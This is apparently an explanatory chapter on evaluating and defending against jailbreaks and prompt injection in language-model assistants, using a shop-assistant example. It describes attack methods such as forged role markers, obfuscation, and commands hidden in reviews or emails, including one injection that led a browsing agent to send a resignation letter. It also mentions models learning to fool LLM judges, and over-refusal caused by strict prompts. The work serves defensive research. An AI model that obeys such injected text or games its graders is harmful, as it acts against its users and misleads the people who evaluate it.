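Suppose a judge misses 10% of successful attacks and counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If an attack really succeeds 80% of the time, the measured rate is 73%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if it succeeds 2% of the time, the measured rate is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the recorded successes are mistakes. A judge that is accurate enough for testing a vulnerable model can therefore give misleading results for a resistant one.

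Repeated attempts make false successes more likely. If the same judge's errors were independent, an attacker who made 100 failed attempts would have a 99% chance of having at least one recorded as a success. An automated attack that keeps whatever the judge accepts may exploit the judge's errors instead of the model's weaknesses.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six ways of judging jailbreaks with human labels on two datasets. All six used the same underlying model, but their agreement with the human labels varied widely. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller criteria and scores them separately, did best on all five measures. StrongREJECT also did well on both datasets. Judges that gave a single overall verdict tended to do worse.

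Companies' own tests have similar problems. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on a jailbreak test in December 2025, OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest seemed to reflect a real decline in how the model handled some requests for illicit help.

A program that checks whether an email was sent avoids most of these errors, because it doesn't have to interpret an answer. But it can detect only outcomes someone has written a check for. In the shop, a check for the exact text of the supplier note would miss a paraphrase.

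### Success after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. A developer who reads "98% resistant" may not expect the 87% figure.

The 2% success rate is realistic for attacks by people. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public competitions, LLMail-Inject and the SaTML CTF, achieved their objective. This rate combines all participants and all levels of defence, so it doesn't predict how any one person would do.

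Real attempts are not independent, partly because they share a target. Suppose one in ten shop assistants has a weakness that lets a certain attack succeed 20% of the time, and the attack never works on the other nine. The average success rate is still 2% per attempt. But after 10 attempts on each assistant, the attacker has beaten only about 9% of them, and even after 100 attempts only 10%. Whenever the probability varies between targets, the share of targets beaten is lower than the formula predicts from the average.

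Learning has the opposite effect, because a customer who sees why the assistant refused can change the next message, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The shop can also respond, for example by blocking the customer's account. The formula is therefore a useful reference point but neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Direct and indirect attackers also get different feedback on their attempts. The customer gets an answer within seconds, but a seller who hides a command in a review may never find out what the assistant did with it. Still, every customer who asks about the product gives the attack another chance to work. The seller could also practise on a similar assistant first, just as GPT-Red practised in a simulation before it attacked the vending machine.

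### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Many published scores come from static tests, in which researchers run a fixed list of known attacks. If a developer has trained a model or filter on similar attacks, a good score may show only that it recognises them. An adaptive attack, by contrast, changes in response to the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used automated attacks and also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The table shows the success rates of the automated attacks.

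| Defence | Type | Aimed at | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt wording | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Injection | Above 90% |
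| PromptGuard | Filter | Injection | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | Injection | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo gives the clearest comparisons because the researchers could change the attacks while keeping the tasks the same. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's original paper reported that the defence missed almost no injections. But under adaptive attack, the model it protected did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

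Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defences, because they followed each original paper's test where they could. Only two of the twelve defences target jailbreaks, so the evidence is uneven across the two families. The researchers tested those two with HarmBench and checked all successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring.

The results apply to a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. In the filter tests, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which the seller in the shop would not normally see. Fewer attacks might therefore succeed against the shop than the table suggests. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, but they object to treating a low score on a fixed list as evidence that a defence is robust.

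On a selected set of scenarios, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time. Human participants scored 100%, but a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, so their score is closer to a success rate after many attempts than to an individual's success rate.

Automated attacks have since improved. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found successful indirect injections against GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did. OpenAI trains GPT-Red alongside models that learn to resist it. Because both adapt, this should be a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but a model that resists GPT-Red may still fail against an attacker that uses different methods.

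Jailbreak tests can let the attacker adapt somewhat by continuing the conversation after a refusal. In 2026 Cisco tested 15 closed models with about 30,000 single messages and 1,456 longer conversations. The table shows attack success rates for five of the models, from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
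|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

By the definitions used here, these are mainly jailbreak tests, although the headline uses the term "prompt injection". The report's categories include hate speech and specialised advice, and Cisco compares its method with HarmBench.

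Nova Micro and Amazon's two other models did better in conversations. If the conversations had only given the same attacks more chances, no model could have improved, so the two tests must differ in other ways too. The conversation figures are also less precise because they come from an average of about 97 conversations per model. At that sample size, a rate near 25% has a margin of roughly 9 percentage points either way.

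Cisco also found that switching on reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the researchers had not seen this kind of difference in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. A score listed only by model name may therefore not apply to the settings a developer uses.

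### Attacks that benchmarks leave out

Even a test with a reliable judge can miss whole types of attack. Damianakis and Psounis counted how often their six classes appeared in benchmarks' attack templates. The table compares four agent benchmarks, including Agent Security Bench (ASB), with the competition. It omits instruction manipulation, which appears in nearly every template.

| Source | Templates | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
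|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94% | 8% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 82% | 9% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| All 13 benchmarks | 4,663 | 35% | 5% | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| LLMail-Inject | 4,000 | 76% | 69% | 67% | 4% | 12% |

If a class counts as covered only when it appears in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates, ASB and InjecAgent cover two of the six classes, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. Obfuscation meets that threshold in AgentDojo and AgentDyn with only four templates across the two. A defence could do well on all four benchmarks without being tested against a message that declares the conversation a simulation.

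Only two sources cover all six classes with injections, and they contribute 154 and 20 templates. A third, Agent-SafetyBench, appears to do so, but 20 of its 24 templates are jailbreaks aimed at safety training, so using it as an injection test would mostly measure resistance to those jailbreaks.

The last two rows suggest that people attacking a live defence choose different methods from people writing a benchmark. The gap is even larger for obfuscation than for structural spoofing. Damianakis and Psounis therefore recommend that every benchmark include several templates from each class and some attacks written against a working defence.

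About 98% of the competition's submissions failed, so the figures mostly show what people tried and don't establish that forging the source worked better than other methods. All the submissions also targeted an email assistant, where forging a message boundary may be a more obvious idea than inventing a role-play scenario.

Poor coverage is also easier to fix than it may appear from the table. AgentDojo's tasks and checks work with any attack text. Nasr and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues both used AgentDojo with their own attacks, so its 36 templates didn't limit what they could find.

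### System cards and independent tests

Companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI reports the two families separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* also has a separate category for instruction-hierarchy tests, which are a kind of conflict test. GPT-5's score of more than 99% belongs to that category, so it doesn't measure how well the model refuses dangerous requests.

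On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyber attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself, and it also uses classifiers to monitor for abuse and investigates misuse afterwards. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse therefore does not show how often the finished product would give harmful help.

Newer models do not always resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A score from before that adjustment would be for a different system from the one OpenAI released.

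In OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat but did worse when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores from the system card as 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and 0.910 for function calls. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, 9% of the attacks through function calls succeeded.

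A perfect score for connectors may also overstate how well the model resists attacks. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.2 system card that its connector and function-call tests came from the same data used to train the model, so they did not measure resistance to new attacks. The same limit applies to the GPT-5.6 tests if OpenAI built them that way.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a direct injection benchmark. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Drops from 12% to 2% and from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold, but an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once at a 2% failure rate and about a 10% chance at 0.1%.

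Companies' published scores for their own models can't easily show whether Claude resists attacks better than GPT, because each company chooses its own test requests and judge. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic partly addressed this by running their internal tests on each other's released models, including tests of jailbreaking and the instruction hierarchy. Outside organisations have since run the same tests on models from several companies.

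In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. On each model, it ran 1,000 randomly assembled combinations of known techniques and 500 expert-guided ones. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while more than $14,200 was not enough to find one on either of the other two models.

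When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 1,000 random combinations, that upper limit is 0.3%. It applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool of documented techniques, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

The AI security company Gray Swan has compared models' resistance to indirect injection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and places Claude models close to the best. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a result of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

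Fakti.bg calls these percentages attack success rates, while UA.News describes Nemotron's as the probability of compromise "across 15 different attacks". That could mean the average over the 15 attacks or the chance that at least one succeeds. If it means the chance that at least one succeeds, and the attacks were independent and equally effective, each would succeed against Nemotron about 17% of the time. The ranking is the same either way, but only an average could be compared with a success rate per attempt from another test.

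### Which scores can be compared

The most reliable comparisons change one thing and keep the rest fixed. OpenAI's figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol qualify if it used the same requests and settings for both, as do FAR.AI's for its four models. Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results also qualify, because they tested the same defence against different attacks.

Valid tests of the same model can produce very different results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in 1,500 attempts. OpenAI measured the model's refusals, while FAR.AI set out to test the surrounding safeguards as well, which may have blocked answers the model would otherwise have given. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak was also much stricter, since an attack that worked on half the requests in a subject area would not have counted.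 The two tests also used different attacks, so comparing their results can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

Injection and jailbreak scores can't be combined into a single measure of security. A shop's AI assistant could refuse every dangerous request and still grant a 25% discount that exceeds its limit. It could also stay within that limit but explain how to make a bomb. A test that covers both should report the two rates separately, along with the number of attempts, the judge, the model's settings, the active safeguards and the share of ordinary tasks completed.

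Jailbreak scores also depend on what each provider forbids. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those for Fable 5, partly because they now allow source code analysis. Some requests like those at issue in the Fable 5 dispute may therefore be allowed on Opus 5. A benchmark that counted every answer to them as a successful jailbreak would give Opus 5 a worse score for answers that Anthropic permits.

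## Which defences work against both families?

The shop's developer can reword the system prompt, add filters, limit what the assistant can do, and choose a provider that has trained its model to resist attacks. Many defences track who wrote a text, which helps against injections but not when a customer openly asks for something forbidden.

### Training on conflicts

Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conversations with three levels of authority, to give language models privilege levels like those in operating systems. The model learned to follow all the instructions when they were compatible, and to ignore lower-ranked text that asked for the opposite of a higher-ranked instruction or for an unrelated task. In the shop example, a request for an answer in French is compatible with the discount cap, but a request for 25% off conflicts with it. The compatible examples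 matter because, as Willison (2024) notes, some instructions in untrusted text are harmless, and a model that refused them all might be worse to use.

Wallace and colleagues' model still refused some harmless requests, a problem that OpenAI researchers later tried to avoid. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The tasks are easy, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so a failure rarely means that the task was too hard. A short program checks each answer, because a model can learn to fool a language model used as a judge.

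Their rule for conflicts starts with the set B₀ of all possible answers and works down through the roles in order of authority. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The developer's cap leaves only answers with discounts of up to 10%. A customer's request for French narrows these to answers in French. A request for a 25% discount changes nothing, because no remaining answer grants it. If the same customer made both requests, the formula, taken literally, would also discard the request for French, because it treats a role's instructions as one set. It is clearly meant to discard only the conflicting request.

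Each task has a placeholder for the attacker's message. A second model without safety guardrails writes a message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, gets feedback on whether it worked, and revises it within a fixed budget. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as a question about a password that the system prompt declares not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses them.

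After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On one set of conversations, its score for conflicts between developer and user rose from 83% to 95%, but its score for conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, offered them a bounty for success, and let them revise their messages. The last row of the table includes an output monitor, a second model that checks each answer.

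| System | Average attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training, with output monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training data because a short program can't reliably judge them. The training still helped against requests for forbidden content. When the system prompt included the safety rules, unsafe behaviour in difficult, safety-sensitive conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful. With the rules in the prompt, a forbidden request becomes a conflict between system and user, which the model has learned to resolve. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) likewise presents requests for disallowed content and prompt injections as cases where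 a model may fail to prioritise the most trusted instruction. But the model must still recognise that the rules forbid a disguised request.

Resistance to indirect injection rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test and from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2. The internal test uses a fixed list of attacks, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

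The training did not reduce the model's scores in science and mathematics, but its answers became somewhat less appealing. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Leaving out the harmless tasks that look forbidden would have done much more damage, lowering helpfulness on the safety-sensitive conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. It would also have raised the average score on conflicts slightly, to 95.7%, so a test that contained only attacks would have ranked the worse model higher.

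Guo and colleagues then trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the improved GPT-5-Mini. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose throughout its training. Hierarchy training also makes a wrong label more dangerous because, as He and colleagues point out, a model trained to obey privileged roles gives more influence to whatever text the software places in them. Attackers exploit this with forged role markers and with files that a harness presents as user messages.

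Real products may need more levels. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on five: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, a user's saved settings, the user's message, and data or tool output. They used preference training, which presents a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. Standard preference training treats all violations as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger demand a wider margin between the two answers when the violation is worse. With the levels numbered from 0 at the top to 4 at the bottom, the extra margin when level j tries to override level i is

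δ(i, j) = 0.3 · (j − i) · (4 − i).

The margin is 4.8 when tool output conflicts with the platform's rules and 1.8 when a customer challenges the discount cap. It is only 0.3, the lowest value in the scheme, when a product review contains instructions to override the customer's request. This is a typical indirect injection, so the formula gives the least weight to a common and harmful attack.

The trained model resolved 83.8% of conflicts correctly, compared with 24.5% before training, and refused 5.7% of harmless prompts. A model given standard preference training resolved 81.4% correctly but refused 12.0% of harmless prompts. The improvement over the original model is smaller than it looks, because that model had never encountered the new markers for the five levels and gave no answer in about half of the conflicts. On plain-text versions of the same conflicts, the original model scored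 66.0% and the trained model scored 79.3%. Bolliger and Jäger tested one small model, with one training run per method and no adaptive attacks.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes another way to make the pairs of right and wrong answers. Two instructions call for different operations on a text, and a program carries out both, so no person or model has to write the answers.

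### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Other methods make the source of a text easier for the model to detect. StruQ puts special delimiters around instructions and data and trains the model to keep them apart. SecAlign uses preference training to teach the model to prefer an answer that follows the real instruction over one that follows an instruction hidden in the data. Bolliger and Jäger cite SecAlign's finding that this training widened the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities 2.8 times more than ordinary fine-tuning did. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated both StruQ and MetaSecAlign, the successor to SecAlign.

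Delimiters mark only the edges of a passage. A method by Wu and colleagues, instructional segment embeddings, marks every token. A model normally begins with one learned vector for each token, and this method adds a second vector for the token's level:

E(x) = E_token(x) + E_segment(level of x).

The word "discount" then enters the model as a slightly different vector, or list of numbers, depending on whether the customer or the developer wrote it. Customers cannot type such a vector, but in Bolliger and Jäger's version the software works out the levels from the delimiters, so a customer who managed to insert a real delimiter would also change the level of the words after it.

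When Bolliger and Jäger removed the segment embeddings from a version with a simpler margin formula, the share of correctly resolved conflicts fell only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They suggest that without the embeddings, the model could tell that a prompt had several levels but not which level each passage belonged to, and so refused by default.

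None of this does much to stop a customer who disguises a request for bomb-making instructions as a product question. The customer did write the message, so correctly labelling it as user text gives the model no further reason to refuse.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes V-Steer, which needs no training and changes the model's calculations while it processes a prompt. An attention head adds up contributions aₜᵢvᵢ from the earlier tokens. V-Steer multiplies the vectors vᵢ of the higher-ranked instruction by 3.5 and those of the conflicting instruction by 0.25. It does this only in heads where the lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the first token of the answer. Applying the change to all heads raised compliance slightly but made repetitive output 14 times as common, at 0.29% of cases.

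Steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% on the simplest conflicts from *Control Illusion*. Across three open models and several kinds of prompt, compliance reached 70% to 92%. On IHEval, a broader benchmark, steering combined with a written reminder of the hierarchy slightly outscored a training-based method on three of four models. Generation was about 1% slower.

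Outside software chooses which passage V-Steer strengthens, so the model does not have to recognise who wrote what. The researchers also used it in reverse to make models favour an intern's instruction over a CEO's. Edelman and colleagues' detector for forged roles similarly relies on the server's record of the sender, but it raises an alarm instead of changing the model's calculations.

However, V-Steer must locate the two conflicting instructions, which a simple text search can do in the benchmark. If a developer knew where the attacker's command was in a long web page, they could just delete it. A cruder version strengthens the whole system prompt and weakens the whole user message, including the task the user wants done. This lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. A gentler setting lowered the score by only 1.9 points and still raised compliance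 on the simplest conflicts to 60.6%. Even the default version lowered scores on two groups of safety tasks by about 8 points when the system and user instructions agreed. The shop's developer, who rents a model, could not use V-Steer unless the provider offered it, because it requires access to the model's internal vectors.

### Rewording the system prompt

Any developer can edit a system prompt, and McCauley and colleagues found that stricter wording improved compliance for some models. For instructions hidden in tool output, they compared system prompts with no warning, a brief warning to distrust tool output, or a detailed explanation of prompt injection. The warnings' benefit depended on the model and on how the hidden instruction arrived.

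Stronger wording in the system prompt may not change a model's underlying preference for the user's instruction. The V-Steer paper added a sentence stressing the system prompt's rule, but three open models still obeyed the rule in at most 32% of conflicts. Almost exactly the same attention units favoured the user's instruction as before.

A developer can also repeat the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text, which researchers call the sandwich defence. Guo and colleagues found that this made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust, with a slight loss of capability. After hierarchy training, the model gained less robustness from such additions and lost more capability, and some additions reduced both. Developers who combine defences therefore can't assume that the benefits add up.

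Against jailbreaks, the developer might tell the model to refuse anything that could cause harm. The model may then refuse more harmful requests simply because it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, distinguish the two possibilities with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at 0. Then

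d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The discriminability d′ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused both equally often would have a d′ of 0. The threshold c measures how readily the model refuses overall, with a lower c meaning that it refuses more requests of both kinds.

The table shows an invented example in which the shop's assistant receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

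| | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80% | 93% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10% | 26% |
| Discriminability d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Threshold c | 0.22 | −0.42 |
| Harmful requests answered, out of 10 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 990 | 99 | 257 |

The stricter prompt prevents about one harmful answer but turns away an additional 158 honest customers. If the developer tested it only on harmful requests, it would look like a clear improvement.

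Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The vaguest versions named a priority such as safety, the next stated explicit conditions, and the clearest added a default for doubtful cases. As clarity increased, the average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435, then 0.363, while d′ stayed close to 2.4. For a model with these averages, moving from the vaguest to the clearest prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 75% to 80%, and of harmless ones from 4.6% to 5.8%. This change comes almost entirely from a lower threshold for refusing, though many developers would accept the extra refusals of harmless requests in exchange for the extra refusals of harmful ones.

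The wording had a small effect on discriminability. Prompts that encouraged direct answers had an average d′ of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for prompts that required evidence. Differences between models were far larger, so a developer who wants better discrimination should probably try a different model before rewording the prompt.

These results come from fixed benchmark requests and don't cover people who reword a request after each refusal. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the answers, and its final labels matched a human's on 72 of 105 answers from the newest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only about 30 requests, so the findings are more reliable for the ten open models.

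Signal detection also helps in judging trained defences. In *IH-Challenge*, unsafe behaviour fell while helpfulness held steady, which suggests that the model got better at telling requests apart. The greater caution of Wallace and colleagues' model may instead have come partly from a lower threshold for refusing.

### Classifiers on input and output

A classifier is a separate program, often another language model, that checks text before it reaches the assistant or answers before they reach the user. Some injection detectors examine the main model's attention or hidden states instead. Others locate the injected passage so software can remove it.

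Output classifiers are well suited to blocking jailbreaks. Instructions for making a bomb are forbidden no matter who asks for them, so the classifier can block them without knowing who wrote the request. Most injections can't be identified from the wording of the output alone, so a classifier also needs the rest of the conversation and a reliable record of who wrote each part.

Guo and colleagues' output monitor is a second copy of the assistant's model. It receives the rules of the instruction hierarchy, the whole conversation with role labels, and the answer, and rates from 1 to 5 how well the answer followed the rules. In their test with human attackers, attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks without the monitor and 7.1% with it. With about 265 tasks per system, chance could account for a difference of roughly 5 points, so this result alone is weak evidence. The monitor also slowed the trained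 attacker's progress, although it did little against fixed attacks.

The human test contained only attacks, so it does not measure how many good answers the monitor would block in ordinary use. A monitor also requires running a second model on every answer. Because this monitor received the attacker's message as well as the answer, an attacker could try to mislead both the assistant and the monitor with the same text.

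Filters that look for known attack phrases are weaker still. David C warns developers against them in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways. More general filters also failed against most of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

### Limits outside the model

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises developers to assume that some prompt injections will succeed. He compares a language model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so developers should use ordinary code to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

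In the shop, that means enforcing the discount cap in the checkout software and keeping the supplier's details out of the model's input, so no wording can extract them. The assistant may still promise a 25% discount, which would annoy the customer and perhaps cause a legal dispute, but it can't charge the lower price.

David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just received a seller's review could do only what the seller could do, so it couldn't open a customer's order history. This is a form of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The rule is inconvenient when a customer wants the assistant to compare reviews and then reorder an item from an earlier purchase.

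Damianakis and Psounis describe a similar working assumption among practitioners, that training cannot make an agent safe if it has access to private data, receives untrusted text and can send data out. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three when EchoLeak worked. Removing any one would have prevented the theft, but each helps make such an assistant useful.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, is meant to keep more of that usefulness. One model writes a plan from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. A second model extracts information from the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks the data against a policy before each action.

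Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to find the best-reviewed kettle and order it. The plan is to fetch the reviews, choose a kettle and place the order. A command hidden in a review can't add a step that emails the customer's address to the seller, because the plan is already fixed. The review could still influence which kettle the second model chooses. The code records that this choice came from untrusted text, so a policy could require the customer to confirm the order.

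Damianakis and Psounis warn that even the strongest of these guarantees cover only attacks on an agent's sequence of actions and its data flow. The model itself can still mistake data for instructions. If the customer asks only for a summary, a dishonest review can make that summary false without triggering any forbidden action. These designs also suit some tasks better than others. An agent that has to follow a written manual, for example, must read the manual before it can fix its plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore describe several architectures for different situations.

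Users can limit an agent's access too. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends browsing while logged out when a task allows it, giving the agent specific instructions, and checking each confirmation request carefully, though this last measure works only if people keep doing it. Developers can also log the agent's tool calls. David C notes that an attacker will probably need several tries, so the failed calls may give an early warning.

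These limits do little against a user who only wants forbidden text, because the harmful result is the answer itself and the assistant must be able to write answers to do its job. A model with no tools, no private data and an empty system prompt can still explain how to make a bomb, because it learned the information in training. CaMeL wouldn't help either, because it would carry out the user's own request. Limits on tools do help when the jailbreaker wants an action. A coding agent without network access can't attack a website, even if someone persuades it to try.

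### Can prompt injection be solved?

David C argues that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. A language model predicts the next token from everything in its input. Training, warnings and labels add a distinction between commands and data, but the system doesn't enforce it. He suggests that an application that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them.

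OpenAI took a similar position two weeks later, in December 2025. It compared prompt injection to scams and said the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis described broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

Providers may still be able to make attacks rare and difficult enough for people to trust agents. OpenAI trained an attacking model to look for weaknesses in Atlas. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, receives the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. In one case, it placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent and improve the safeguards around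 it. Outsiders cannot inspect the agent's private reasoning and usually have less computing power, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks first. Its stated goal is an agent that people can trust like a competent, security-aware colleague.

Guo and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender, each against a fixed opponent. The rising success of their attacker therefore shows that a fixed model can still be broken, but not that a model that keeps training would be. They propose training the two together, with programs checking the results so that neither drifts from the real goal.

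The architecture of language models doesn't rule out very low error rates, since even a small transformer can in principle read role markers correctly. The NCSC's argument shows only that a language model has no built-in guarantee against mistakes. But attackers can try many times. At the lowest rate in Guo and colleagues' human test, 0.2% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. That risk might be acceptable for an assistant that summarises reviews, but not for one that can transfer a company's money. For the second assistant, limits in ordinary code remain useful even if the model becomes more resistant, because they can guarantee that certain actions never happen.

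### Coverage of each defence

Hierarchy training and output classifiers seem most likely to work against both families. Hierarchy training requires the prohibition to be in the system prompt, and a classifier for injections requires information about who asked for what. The table's entries for code checks and secrets are based only on how these measures work, while the other entries also draw on the test results.

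| Defence | Jailbreak | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy training | Helps if the system prompt states what is forbidden | Helps, but people still broke 11.7% of tasks in one test | Helps on fixed tests, but not if software gives the text the wrong role |
| Delimiters and segment embeddings | Little effect when the label is already correct | Can help if developer and user have separate levels | The main purpose, but adaptive attacks defeated StruQ and MetaSecAlign |
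| Steering | Can strengthen a written safety rule, with little evidence so far | Large gains on fixed conflicts in open models | Limited by the need to locate the attacker's command |
| Stricter system prompt | More refusals, including of harmless requests | Helps some models | Depends on the model and the route |
| Classifiers | Suited to recognising forbidden text | Need the developer's rules | Need to know what the user requested |
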